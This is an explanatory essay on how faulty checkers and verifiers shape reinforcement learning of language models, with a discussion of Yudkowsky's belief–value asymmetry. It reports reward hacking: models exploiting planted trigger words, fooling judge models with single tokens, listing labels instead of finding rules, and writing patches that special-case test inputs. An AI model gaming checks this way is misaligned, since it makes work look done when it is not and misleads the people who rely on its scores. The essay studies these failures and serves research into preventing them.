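# How reality's feedback reaches AI systems through measurements that can be wrong or exploited

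## How does a learner find out that it is wrong?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers improve it by scoring what it writes and adjusting its internal numbers to make text like the high-scoring text more likely. Programming exercises are a simple example. The model is asked to write, say, a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A second program then runs the model's code on a test suite, which is a set of inputs with an expected output for each. The score is 1 if every output matches and 0 otherwise, and the training process gets no other feedback on the code.

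*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run of this kind at Amazon. The team took an open model that had already had other training and assembled 29,405 programming problems. The model made 64 attempts at each problem drawn, and the team ran every attempt in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) against at most 50 tests. On a test kept out of training, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 68.6 to 75.9 per cent. The team kept the version that scored highest on that same test, so the figure probably overstates the improvement a little. Still, the model did learn something about programming from feedback consisting only of ones and zeros.

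Researchers call the digit a reward. Whatever produces it, such as a test suite, an answer key, another model or a person, is a checker, or "verifier" in many papers. Checkers make mistakes, and a mistaken reward looks the same as a correct one. Suppose the test suite for the median problem contains only lists of odd length. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle element passes and gets a 1, although it fails on the list 1, 2, 3, 10, whose median is 2.5. This is a false positive, a wrong answer that the checker accepts. If instead whoever wrote the suite miscalculated one expected output, a correct program gets a 0, which is a false negative.

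### The belief–value asymmetry

Part of the worry about advanced AI rests on the claim that feedback from reality corrects a learner's false beliefs but not its bad values. This claim is called the belief–value asymmetry. Its best-known statement is item 21 of "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of difficulties that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks make advanced AI lethal by default.

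Yudkowsky starts with questions about what the environment is like and which of a system's outputs would bring about which results. These questions have roughly one answer, and a system that gets them wrong makes wrong predictions. Yudkowsky writes that "when you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." In training, a wrong prediction raises the predictive loss, a score of how badly a model predicted recorded data. Gradient descent then corrects the error by changing the model's internal numbers in small steps that lower the loss, and the correction fits in with everything else the model has learned to predict.

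On this account, aims are different. A utility function ranks outcomes and so guides what a system tries to bring about, and endlessly many such rankings are self-consistent. Two systems with different rankings may behave alike on every training case and differently afterwards. Since both did equally well in training, it did not favour the one the builders wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its good conduct will.

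Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for reproduction, yet their descendants went to the Moon and invented contraception. He grants elsewhere in the list that this is one case, and readers may reasonably doubt how much natural selection reveals about gradient descent.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, published a companion statement the same year. He compares good reasoning to a well into which many kinds of training push a system, because they all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. The well doesn't determine what the system is trying to achieve, and "there's no analogous alignment well to slide into". In his fictional example, a team trains a system not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and not to resist shutdown. When the system's abilities suddenly widen, the first correction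 holds and the second fails. Soares says he is summarising his position here, not arguing for it.

In item 18 of his list, Yudkowsky denies that a reward signal is a reliable ground truth about whether a system did what its operators wanted, because a system can also earn a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it. In item 19 he extends the point to instruments in general, saying that nobody knows a function of a webcam's picture that guarantees the safety of the people outside the frame. In item 20 he argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would learn the errors along with the preferences.

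Yudkowsky wrote these entries about alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its builders intend, but the reasoning does not depend on that subject. The reward for a working program also comes from a measuring instrument, and a program can earn it without working. According to item 21, reality settles which outputs bring about which results, so programming belongs on the side of beliefs. Some of the feedback that is supposed to correct beliefs therefore arrives in the form that Yudkowsky warns against in item 18. He could answer that item 21 is about predictive losses, not rewards. I think that answer has some force, but how much depends on what lies between the world and the learner.

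### From the world to the update

A correction reaches a learner in several steps. An instrument responds to the state of the world and leaves a record, scoring code turns the record into a number, and training uses the number to change the policy, which is the learner's current rule for producing answers or actions. An error can enter at any step.

In the programming case, the relevant state of the world is whether the program does what the problem asks on every input it might receive. What the problem asks can be unclear even before anything is measured. The wording of the median problem, for example, doesn't specify what the function should return for an empty list. If the test writer had one answer in mind and the model picks another, no measurement can determine which is right.

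The instrument is the test suite together with the machine that runs it. Write the suite as pairs of an input I and an expected output O. Then the standard reward for a program C is

R(C) = 1 if running C on I gives O for every pair in the suite, and 0 otherwise.

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) notes that this reward is reliable only if the test suite is complete and the expected outputs are trustworthy. No finite suite is complete for a function that accepts any list of numbers. Chang and colleagues cap the suite at 50 tests and use the same 50 for every attempt at a problem. This keeps the reward from drifting between attempts, but whatever those tests miss, they miss every time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on a recent set of models, describes test results as deterministic rewards that "directly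 reflect functional correctness". But determinism only guarantees that the same program gets the same result each time, and that result can be wrong.

The run then leaves a record, such as an exit code, printed output or a log. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints a minimal checker, labelled as a teaching skeleton, that gives 0 to any program that runs longer than three seconds, whether the program was hopelessly slow or the machine was busy. Chang and colleagues took more care over this in a later stage of their training, in which the model works through a command line. When a sandbox failed to start, a connection dropped or the checker itself timed out, they marked the attempt as aborted and removed it before computing anything, instead of counting it as the model's failure. Early in the programming stage, between 11 and 28 per cent of the attempts in each round hit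 the length limit before the model had finished, and the team left those out of the update too. After they doubled the limit, almost none reached it.

Scoring code then turns the record into a number, using rules that people have to choose because observation doesn't settle them. For example, a program that passes 40 of 50 tests could receive 0 or 0.8. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares these two rules. The second gives a learner feedback on partial progress before it can fully solve a problem. Scoring code can also reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, gives the example of a program that compares answers character by character and so may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

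Chang and colleagues ran into reward hacking at this link, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. They were training a model to answer hard factual questions by searching the web, and at first they gave a small bonus for putting the final answer in the required format. The model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. They then removed the bonus and gave positive reward only if the model had used a tool successfully at least twice. This rule confirms that the searches ran but not that the answer came from them, so a model can still recall an answer from memory, run two searches it doesn't use, and collect the reward. The team acknowledge this gap and look for such cases by reading transcripts.

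The last step is the update. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at one problem and the training code compares each attempt with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each failing one a push of −0.25, before rescaling by the spread of the group. If the checker wrongly passed one of the four, that attempt gets the same +0.75 as the others, and the model shifts towards whatever produced it. Gupta and Joshi write that the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, there is no push.

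The rescaling can also do damage. In the web-search stage, a judging model gave partial credit, and it did not always give the same answer the same score. Chang and colleagues calculated that, after the usual rescaling, a lone success in a group of 16 gets a push of +3.75 whether it beat the rest by a full point or by a tenth of a point, though a tenth of a point may only reflect the judge's inconsistency. When they ran the stage without the rescaling, the model scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions over the course of training, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 with it. Both runs used the same judge, so the difference came entirely from how the update used the judge's scores.

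### Prediction, preference and verification

How much of this path a learner has to deal with depends on the kind of training. Developers of language models combine three main kinds.

In pretraining, a model reads an enormous quantity of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If it gave the actual next piece of text a probability p, the loss for that piece is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Gradient descent lowers the average loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of the result. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, a pretrained model supplies George W. Bush and then rambles on through senators, executive orders and calendar trivia, as web pages do. The model has learned a great many facts, but its loss measures agreement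 with text, so where the text repeats a popular misconception, the model lowers its loss by predicting the misconception.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on people's judgements. Developers first teach the model to answer questions, using example answers. Then they show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers, and they fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Usually they fit it so that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

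e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r is the score that the reward model gives. Finally the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely, normally with a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. The penalty is there because, in Lambert's words, the reward is "at best a proxy objective". Push hard enough on the proxy and the answers get worse while the score goes on rising.

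The opening example uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model that made the method popular, explains that its developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because those models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. An earlier report from the same company, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), describes checking by rule as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". That description is fair on present evidence, but some researchers have treated such checks as exact. Gupta and Joshi object that a checker "is not an oracle" but a program, sometimes another model, that can itself fail. They also find that the damage depends less on how often a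 checker errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

### A record the learner cannot touch

That finding points to a difference between pretraining and the other two methods that matters a good deal for the asymmetry. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off and earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F. The thermostat's actions change the temperature. A forecaster that learns from last winter's temperature log also has a higher loss when it is wrong, but it cannot change the log. If the thermostat's sensor is directly above the heater, short bursts of heat keep the sensor at 70 while the far end of the room stays cold, and the thermostat still earns the reward. Trial and error settles on short bursts because they are rewarded, without the thermostat needing any intent to cheat.

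Training by prediction minimises the average of −log π(y|x), where π is the policy and the pairs of context x and continuation y come from a fixed collection. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the average of R(x, y), where x is a problem and the policy itself produces the answer y, so the answers that the checker scores change as the policy changes. An error in the fixed collection makes up the same share of the data throughout training, and the model learns it at that rate. An error in R may affect one answer in a thousand at the start and most answers by the end, because training shifts the policy towards whatever R scores highly.

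The collection of training examples is fixed only for one learner during one run. Chang and colleagues drew the example answers for their first training stage from 17 public datasets, several of which contain text generated by other models. A model can pick up bad habits from such text. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which some models took up reward hacking after training on another model's transcripts, though only 1.2 per cent of those transcripts contained any.

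Models learn both beliefs and values from records and from scores. They learn polite and harmless conduct partly by imitating a fixed record of example answers. They learn much of their mathematics and programming from scores, and that share has grown. Lambert estimates that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million for pretraining, and adds that the compute used for this later training has since grown dramatically. A defence of the asymmetry based on predictive losses therefore covers a shrinking part of how models acquire their skills.

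The Amazon recipe offers some support to both sides. Chang and colleagues ordered their training stages by how easily a policy could game the reward. Mathematics and programming come first, and training for concise, helpful and harmless answers comes last because its reward model is the most vulnerable. A believer in the asymmetry would predict roughly this order. But the clearest case of reward hacking that Chang and colleagues describe came from a reward for finding facts, while their training in following instructions, which relied partly on a judging model, showed no serious hacking. This is a single recipe, and they say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons.

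Yudkowsky's argument holds only if errors in beliefs get corrected, the corrections all push towards the same answer, and neither is true of values. Faulty instruments can leave errors in beliefs uncorrected. It is less clear whether they can also make the corrections push towards different answers, which bears on whether beliefs and values differ in kind or only in degree. If corrections to both reach the learner through instruments that err, and that the learner can sometimes influence, how much of the difference remains?

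## Which errors in a checker can a learner exploit?

A model can learn to exploit a checker's errors when they depend on something in its answers, such as a phrase or format that makes the checker accept a wrong answer. It can't learn to trigger errors that occur at random. This is mostly why some checkers that give the wrong reward to a large share of answers still train a good model, while others that rarely err at the start of training leave the model worse than it began.

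### How error rates change the reward

Let r* be the reward that the designer intends, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the reward that the checker gives. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker by two rates. The false-positive rate, ρ⁺, is the chance that a wrong answer gets a 1. The false-negative rate, ρ⁻, is the chance that a right answer gets a 0. If those chances are the same for all wrong answers and for all right answers, the average reward is

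E[r | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*.

If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers (ρ⁺ = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (ρ⁻ = 0.1), wrong answers earn 0.2 on average and right answers earn 0.9. The difference, 0.7, is Youden's index, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a checker that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones.

GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so ρ⁺ cancels out and J remains. Suppose a quarter of the attempts at a problem are right. The average reward is then 0.375, so before any rescaling, a right attempt gets an average push of +0.525 and a wrong one gets −0.175. The checker's errors shrink both average pushes to 70 per cent of what a perfect checker would give, but don't reverse either.

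If the same checker also always accepted wrong answers that contain a particular phrase, such an answer would earn 1.0 and get a push of +0.625, which is more than a right answer gets. Even if the model came to answer every question correctly, the average reward would be 0.9, so right answers would get no push on average, while a wrong answer with the phrase would still get +0.1. Training would settle only when the model gave a wrong answer containing the phrase every time, because every reward would then be 1 and no attempt would beat the average.

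Fixing the false negatives would only partly remove the incentive to use the phrase. With ρ⁻ = 0, a right answer earns 1.0, the same as the phrase, but a model that is right only a quarter of the time earns 0.4 on average by trying honestly. The phrase earns 1.0 however hard the problem is, so its advantage is greatest on the hardest problems.

Training can reinforce only what the model has already written, so the model must first produce the phrase by chance. Each rewarded use then makes the next one more likely. If the phrase appears in one sample in a million, the probability that 100,000 samples include it at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 10 per cent. If it appears in one sample in a hundred, the 64 attempts that the Amazon team drew for each programming problem would include it nearly half the time.

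### Errors that strike at random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Let p be the share of a model's answers to some problem that are wrong. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the spread (the standard deviation) of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. If p is exactly 1, nothing changes, so even a perfect checker can't teach a model to solve a problem that it never solves by luck.

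They tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, by flipping test results at chosen rates while it trained on 10,239 Python problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the held-out problems at the first attempt. This rose to 20.8 per cent after training with unaltered results, and to 18.6 per cent with the error rates of the example above. With J at 0, it reached 13.4 per cent. With J at −0.1, where the checker is slightly worse than a coin toss, it fell to 0.16 per cent.

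Even here, J doesn't capture everything. At a J of 0.3, a run with only false negatives reached 16.0 per cent and a run with only false positives reached 14.6. One reason is that the equation divides the update by the spread σ. Early on, when most answers are wrong, frequent false positives give ones to many of the wrong answers, which widens σ and weakens the update. For a model that is wrong 87 per cent of the time, the update is a little more than twice as strong in the run with false negatives.

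Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. They acknowledge that their experiments were too short to confirm the endpoint, and the result assumes no penalty for straying from the starting model. With a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, kept the penalty and fixed the training length. Random flips lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may have come from omitting a standard limit on the size of each update.

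Other experiments also found considerable tolerance of wrong rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Ang Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which makes J only 0.2 on average. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent for clean rewards. At 50 per cent, where J is 0, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

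The title of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's 2026 paper, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, suggests that training can tolerate errors in the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the rewards of up to 15 per cent of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10 per cent of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. With a small model as the judge, training levelled off at a reward of 0.704, against 0.871 with a larger judge. The title's claim fits the artificial flips better than the small judge, whose mistakes need not be random.

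### Planted triggers

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a checker's errors follow a pattern. The paper calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on some property of the answer. Most real checkers err systematically, including unit tests that miss a case and human raters who favour confident prose.

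In one experiment, researchers trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always determine the right answer. They planted faults in the checker and also scored the same attempts with an exact checker. One fault made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", and another made it accept any answer containing "Certainly". Afterwards they gave each model 500 new sums.

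Trained with a correct checker, Qwen3-1.7B got 85.6 per cent right at the first attempt. When the checker randomly accepted half of all wrong answers, it still got 82.2 per cent. With the "Certainly" fault it levelled off at 64.3 per cent, and with the "python" fault it fell from about 20 per cent before training to 0.6 per cent. A larger model, OLMo3-7B, showed the same pattern, scoring 93.5 per cent with the correct checker, 54.3 with the "Certainly" fault and 2.0 with the "python" fault.

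The two words did different damage because models learned different habits along with them. Models trained with the "Certainly" fault opened with that word and then mostly worked through the problem properly, while those trained with the "python" fault wrote code they could not run and made up its output. Once almost every attempt contained the trigger, almost every attempt earned a reward of 1, so the reward no longer distinguished good arithmetic from bad.

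The "Certainly" model got at least one of its 16 attempts right on 90.0 per cent of the sums, almost the same as the 91.0 per cent of the model with a correct checker. It could still do the arithmetic, but less reliably. The "python" model did so on only 4.0 per cent, down from 86.2 per cent before training. Arithmetic is among the things Yudkowsky expects reality to correct, but here the correction had to pass through the checker.

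To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They score each attempt with the exact checker, work out how far it beats or trails its group, and average this over the attempts that contain the trigger. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then planted about 60 different three-word triggers, one per training run. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

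| Planted trigger | Share of attempts containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Training plateaus if the trigger accompanies good work and collapses if the trigger is common and accompanies bad work. The model trained with "reason step by", for example, ended up repeating its instructions without answering. In the last row, the model wrote "let me verify" about 15 times in each early training step and earned full marks each time. The simple calculation with the always-accepted phrase predicts that it would take up the habit, but it dropped the phrase. Egashira and colleagues think this happened because correct answers, which were becoming more common, seldom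 contained it. A model must therefore stumble on a trigger to exploit it, but that isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable only if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Other runs support this. A model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during its run, and it learned as if the checker were sound. The base models also did not exploit the "python" fault when it accepted wrong answers only half the time. When it accepted them 80 per cent of the time, they learned much more slowly but did not collapse completely.

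The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. One faulty checker accepted any answer within a certain distance above or below the true sum. Egashira and colleagues then changed it to accept wrong answers on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The models did worse, apparently because the narrower fault pushed them consistently in one direction.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so nearly all right answers failed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese and learned the arithmetic, while OLMo found a way to confuse the language detector. But if a checker rejects every answer on some topic, the model can't avoid the errors and learns nothing on that topic.

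Replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at every tenth step mostly turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required the exact checker at every second step. In most of these runs the models learned to produce correct working, although they kept writing the trigger alongside it.

### Faults that nobody planted

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers by hand, so their results don't show how often a real checker has such a fault, or how often a model finds it. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements relevant to the first question. On the 500 mathematics problems that Lv and colleagues used, a rule-based program that compared final answers rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so its J is about 0.5. That value alone would predict only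 slower learning.

Some of the judges' false positives are very easy to trigger. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judging models responses that contained no answer, such as a lone punctuation mark or the stock phrase that often introduces a worked solution. GPT-4o wrongly approved punctuation alone up to 35 per cent of the time. Across the ten test phrases, Gupta and Joshi report average false-positive rates of 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 6.0 per cent for OpenAI's o1, and add that larger judges are not reliably safer. In a training run with a susceptible judge, 94.26 per cent of the model's outputs became a two-word heading. Zhao and colleagues also trained judges that approved almost none of these phrases, but they did not test those judges as the reward for a model in training.

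Luck seems to affect whether a learner exploits a judge's errors. In a later study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Li, Wu and Liu repeated one training run ten times against a judge that answered only yes or no. Five of the runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. Retraining the judge on the tokens (short pieces of text) that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but a new search still found tokens that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.

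A model can exploit a checker that works as designed but tests too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that ask for a rule behind a set of labelled examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the model's output gave every example its correct label. Models trained with RLVR often gave up looking for a rule and listed each train's label, which was accurate for those trains but could not be used to label a new one.

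Helff and colleagues found the shortcut in GPT-5 and Olmo3, which had this kind of training, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which did not. The two groups of models differ in many other ways, so a training run that Gupta and Joshi report is better evidence about the cause. In that run, the checker's reward and the true reward diverged from about step 250, and by step 500 they differed by 3.5 points out of 10. A checker that also tested the answer on differently presented versions of the same puzzle kept the difference near zero. This repair worked because the researchers already knew which shortcut to block.

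### A task where the true reward is always known

Outside arithmetic and puzzles, researchers seldom know the true reward for each attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which they do. The model has to explain why access rules allowed or blocked a software agent's action by citing the features behind the decision. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A program can check all 124,416 combinations to find exactly which features account for a decision. The model's true score falls if it omits relevant features or cites irrelevant ones.

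One deliberately faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to cite unnecessary features, in one case citing eight when three accounted for the decision. Over 150 training steps, its true score on unseen rules fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the faulty checker scored it at 0.940. Training against the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

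A different fault, a rule missing from the checker's copy of the rules, did no harm. By the end of training, this checker scored the models' explanations at least 0.3 too low, yet the models finished at 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact reward. The scores were wrong but still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the update depends on that ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore suggest testing a checker before training by measuring how often it prefers the worse of two explanations and whether it tends to score too high or too low. At a similar rate of wrong preferences, checkers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage.

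Random errors in this study were sometimes about as bad as the padding. When the checker had a 15 per cent chance of misreading each feature, which corrupts about 80 per cent of all scores, the true score ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another.

Padding appeared again in all ten runs with different software and models, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. None of the possible causes that the team tested accounted for the difference. No model had more than about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and all the training was on one narrow kind of explanation. One result hints that a more capable learner, such as a larger model, may find faults that a weaker one misses. Extra preliminary training made one model better at the task, and the damage rose from too small to measure to 0.087.

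### Structure and rate

The main conclusion of Gupta and Joshi's survey is that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Some errors are neither random nor exploitable, because they follow a pattern that the model can't trigger. Mistakes in an answer key are one example, since they are tied to particular questions and the model can't make them appear elsewhere by changing its wording. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers that the model had given. Replacing 10 per cent of the key lowered the average score on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points, and replacing all of it lowered the average by 9.8. Scores fell steadily as the error rate rose.

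This distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement in the field. One paper calls imperfect checkers good enough and another calls noisy data destructive, but they studied different kinds of error. The survey's conclusion still rests on narrow evidence. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, most of the tasks were mathematical, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

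Developers can look for exploitable faults before training a model against the checker. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), Ray proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. The results with "let me verify" suggest that this search would also find faults that a model never exploits. Predicting which faults a model will exploit requires a theory of how exploitable errors grow, and Gupta and Joshi call the lack of one the largest gap in the field. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) takes a first step by deriving conditions under which training raises the checker's reward while lowering correctness. It also derives a correction that uses true labels for a sample of answers. So far the evidence for that correction comes from simple one-step decision problems, which are much easier to analyse than a language model in training.

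## Why do agents trained on faulty unit tests still learn to program?

Models trained with unit tests as the source of reward get better at programming, even though the tests often accept wrong programs. The main reason seems to be that exploiting a gap in one exercise's tests usually earns reward only on that exercise, while learning to program earns reward on all of them. Learning breaks down when a single trick works on every exercise, as can happen when the model is able to rewrite the tests. Most of the evidence comes from small models and short training runs.

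### How faulty are the tests?

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often test suites accept wrong code, mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. For each report, a model has to change the project's code so that the tests pass. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches for 49 of these tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Some of the passing patches were correct fixes, so Rajan ran each one and counted it as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the project's own fix. The tests accepted an exploit on 11 tasks, or 22.4 per cent. An earlier version of the audit gave 28.6 per cent because it included three tasks on which Claude had only reproduced the fix.

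The rate depends on which model is looking for exploits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them on 57.8 per cent of the tasks, averaged over three runs. But Rajan had shown both models the first lines of the correct fix, which a model in training wouldn't see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0 per cent. A patch that differs from the project's fix can also be acceptable. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates are 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. All 49 tasks come from two projects. On R2E-Gym, a collection that developers use for training, exploits passed on between 2 and 4 of the 16 usable tasks.

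These rates show what the tests let through when somebody tries to fool them. Models that are trying to fix the bug submit fewer wrong patches. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, learned from 5,016 recorded attempts that its developers kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4 per cent behaved differently from it on a case that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them and judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. Including a second model's review gives a range of 6.4 to 10.5 per cent, but no person labelled any of the patches.

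Some of the wrong fixes look like gaming. One patch gave special treatment to the exact input that the test checked, and another recognised the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. Others were ordinary bad work, such as a patch that made a login service stop running its security checks. The agent trained on these data still solves 40.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, though the tests behind that score have the same kind of gaps. The agent learned by imitation, so training did not amplify the wrong fixes in its data.

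### Original tests against extended tests

Rajan's audit measures the tests but not their effect on a model in training. Zhang (2026) tested that effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and preregistered the experiment by fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

The exercises came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A separate project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 more automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, on 250 of the problems. In one version of the run, the reward came from the original tests, and in the other it came from the extra tests alone. Zhang ran each version for 400 steps with the same five random seeds and kept everything else the same. Zhang then tested the models from both versions on 292 held-out problems,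 always scoring them with the larger kind of test suite.

The model trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but finished 0.20 points behind the other model on the held-out problems. Zhang had decided in advance to tolerate any loss below 1.5 points, and the loss was below 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence.

A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones isn't necessarily wrong, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 rewarded programs of this kind under written rules that a person had approved, and found that 47.57 per cent were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4 to 60.5 per cent. Most of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, or required a convention that the problem hadn't stated. The share was 68.84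 per cent under the first set of rules and fell as the person excused more cases. For two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, the shares were 45.37 and 62.78 per cent, but Zhang checked the Llama programs least thoroughly.

The original tests rewarded a good deal of wrong code, and the model's measured skill hardly suffered. But training didn't add much skill in either version. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second set, an average gain of about 2 points. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points from the original tests, which would be more than a third of that gain. Zhang makes no claim about models larger than 1.5 billion parameters or about much longer runs. In an 800-step follow-up with the DeepSeek and Llama models, the share of the reward going to wrong programs did not grow. For the Llama model this is weak evidence,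 since the follow-up would have missed a rise of about four points more often than not.

### Why did the wrong programs do so little damage?

Part of the explanation is that most programs that pass the tests are correct. Throughout Zhang's main run, about 15 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and only about half of those were wrong. Roughly 93 of every 100 rewarded programs were therefore correct or had no known fault. In Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors, such a checker has a J well above zero, so wrong answers shouldn't spread.

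This can't be the whole explanation, because a fault that is rare at first can become common once a model learns to trigger it. On some problems, most passing programs are also wrong. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and flagged 77 problems whose original tests passed programs that looked wrong. On those problems, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the others. In 11.9 per cent of the groups where at least one attempt passed, the extra tests rejected every passing attempt, so all of the upward push went to attempts that failed them. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the rewarded programs that fail the extra tests.

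The model probably avoided getting steadily worse on the rest of its work because a wrong program is rewarded on one problem, while skill is rewarded on all of them. The faulty median program from the opening example earns its reward only when the problem asks for a median. Reading the instructions carefully and handling an empty input raise the reward on many problems. Training on all 250 problems adjusts the same internal numbers, so the adjustments towards general habits add up, while those towards particular mistakes mostly don't.

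Zhang did not test this argument directly, but some of the results fit it. On the problem that leaked the most reward over time, the 55 genuinely wrong programs were all different, so the model had not settled on one that it could repeat. A search for the usual signs of deliberate gaming found none. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model could exploit the planted "python" fault repeatedly, because the same word earned a reward on every sum.

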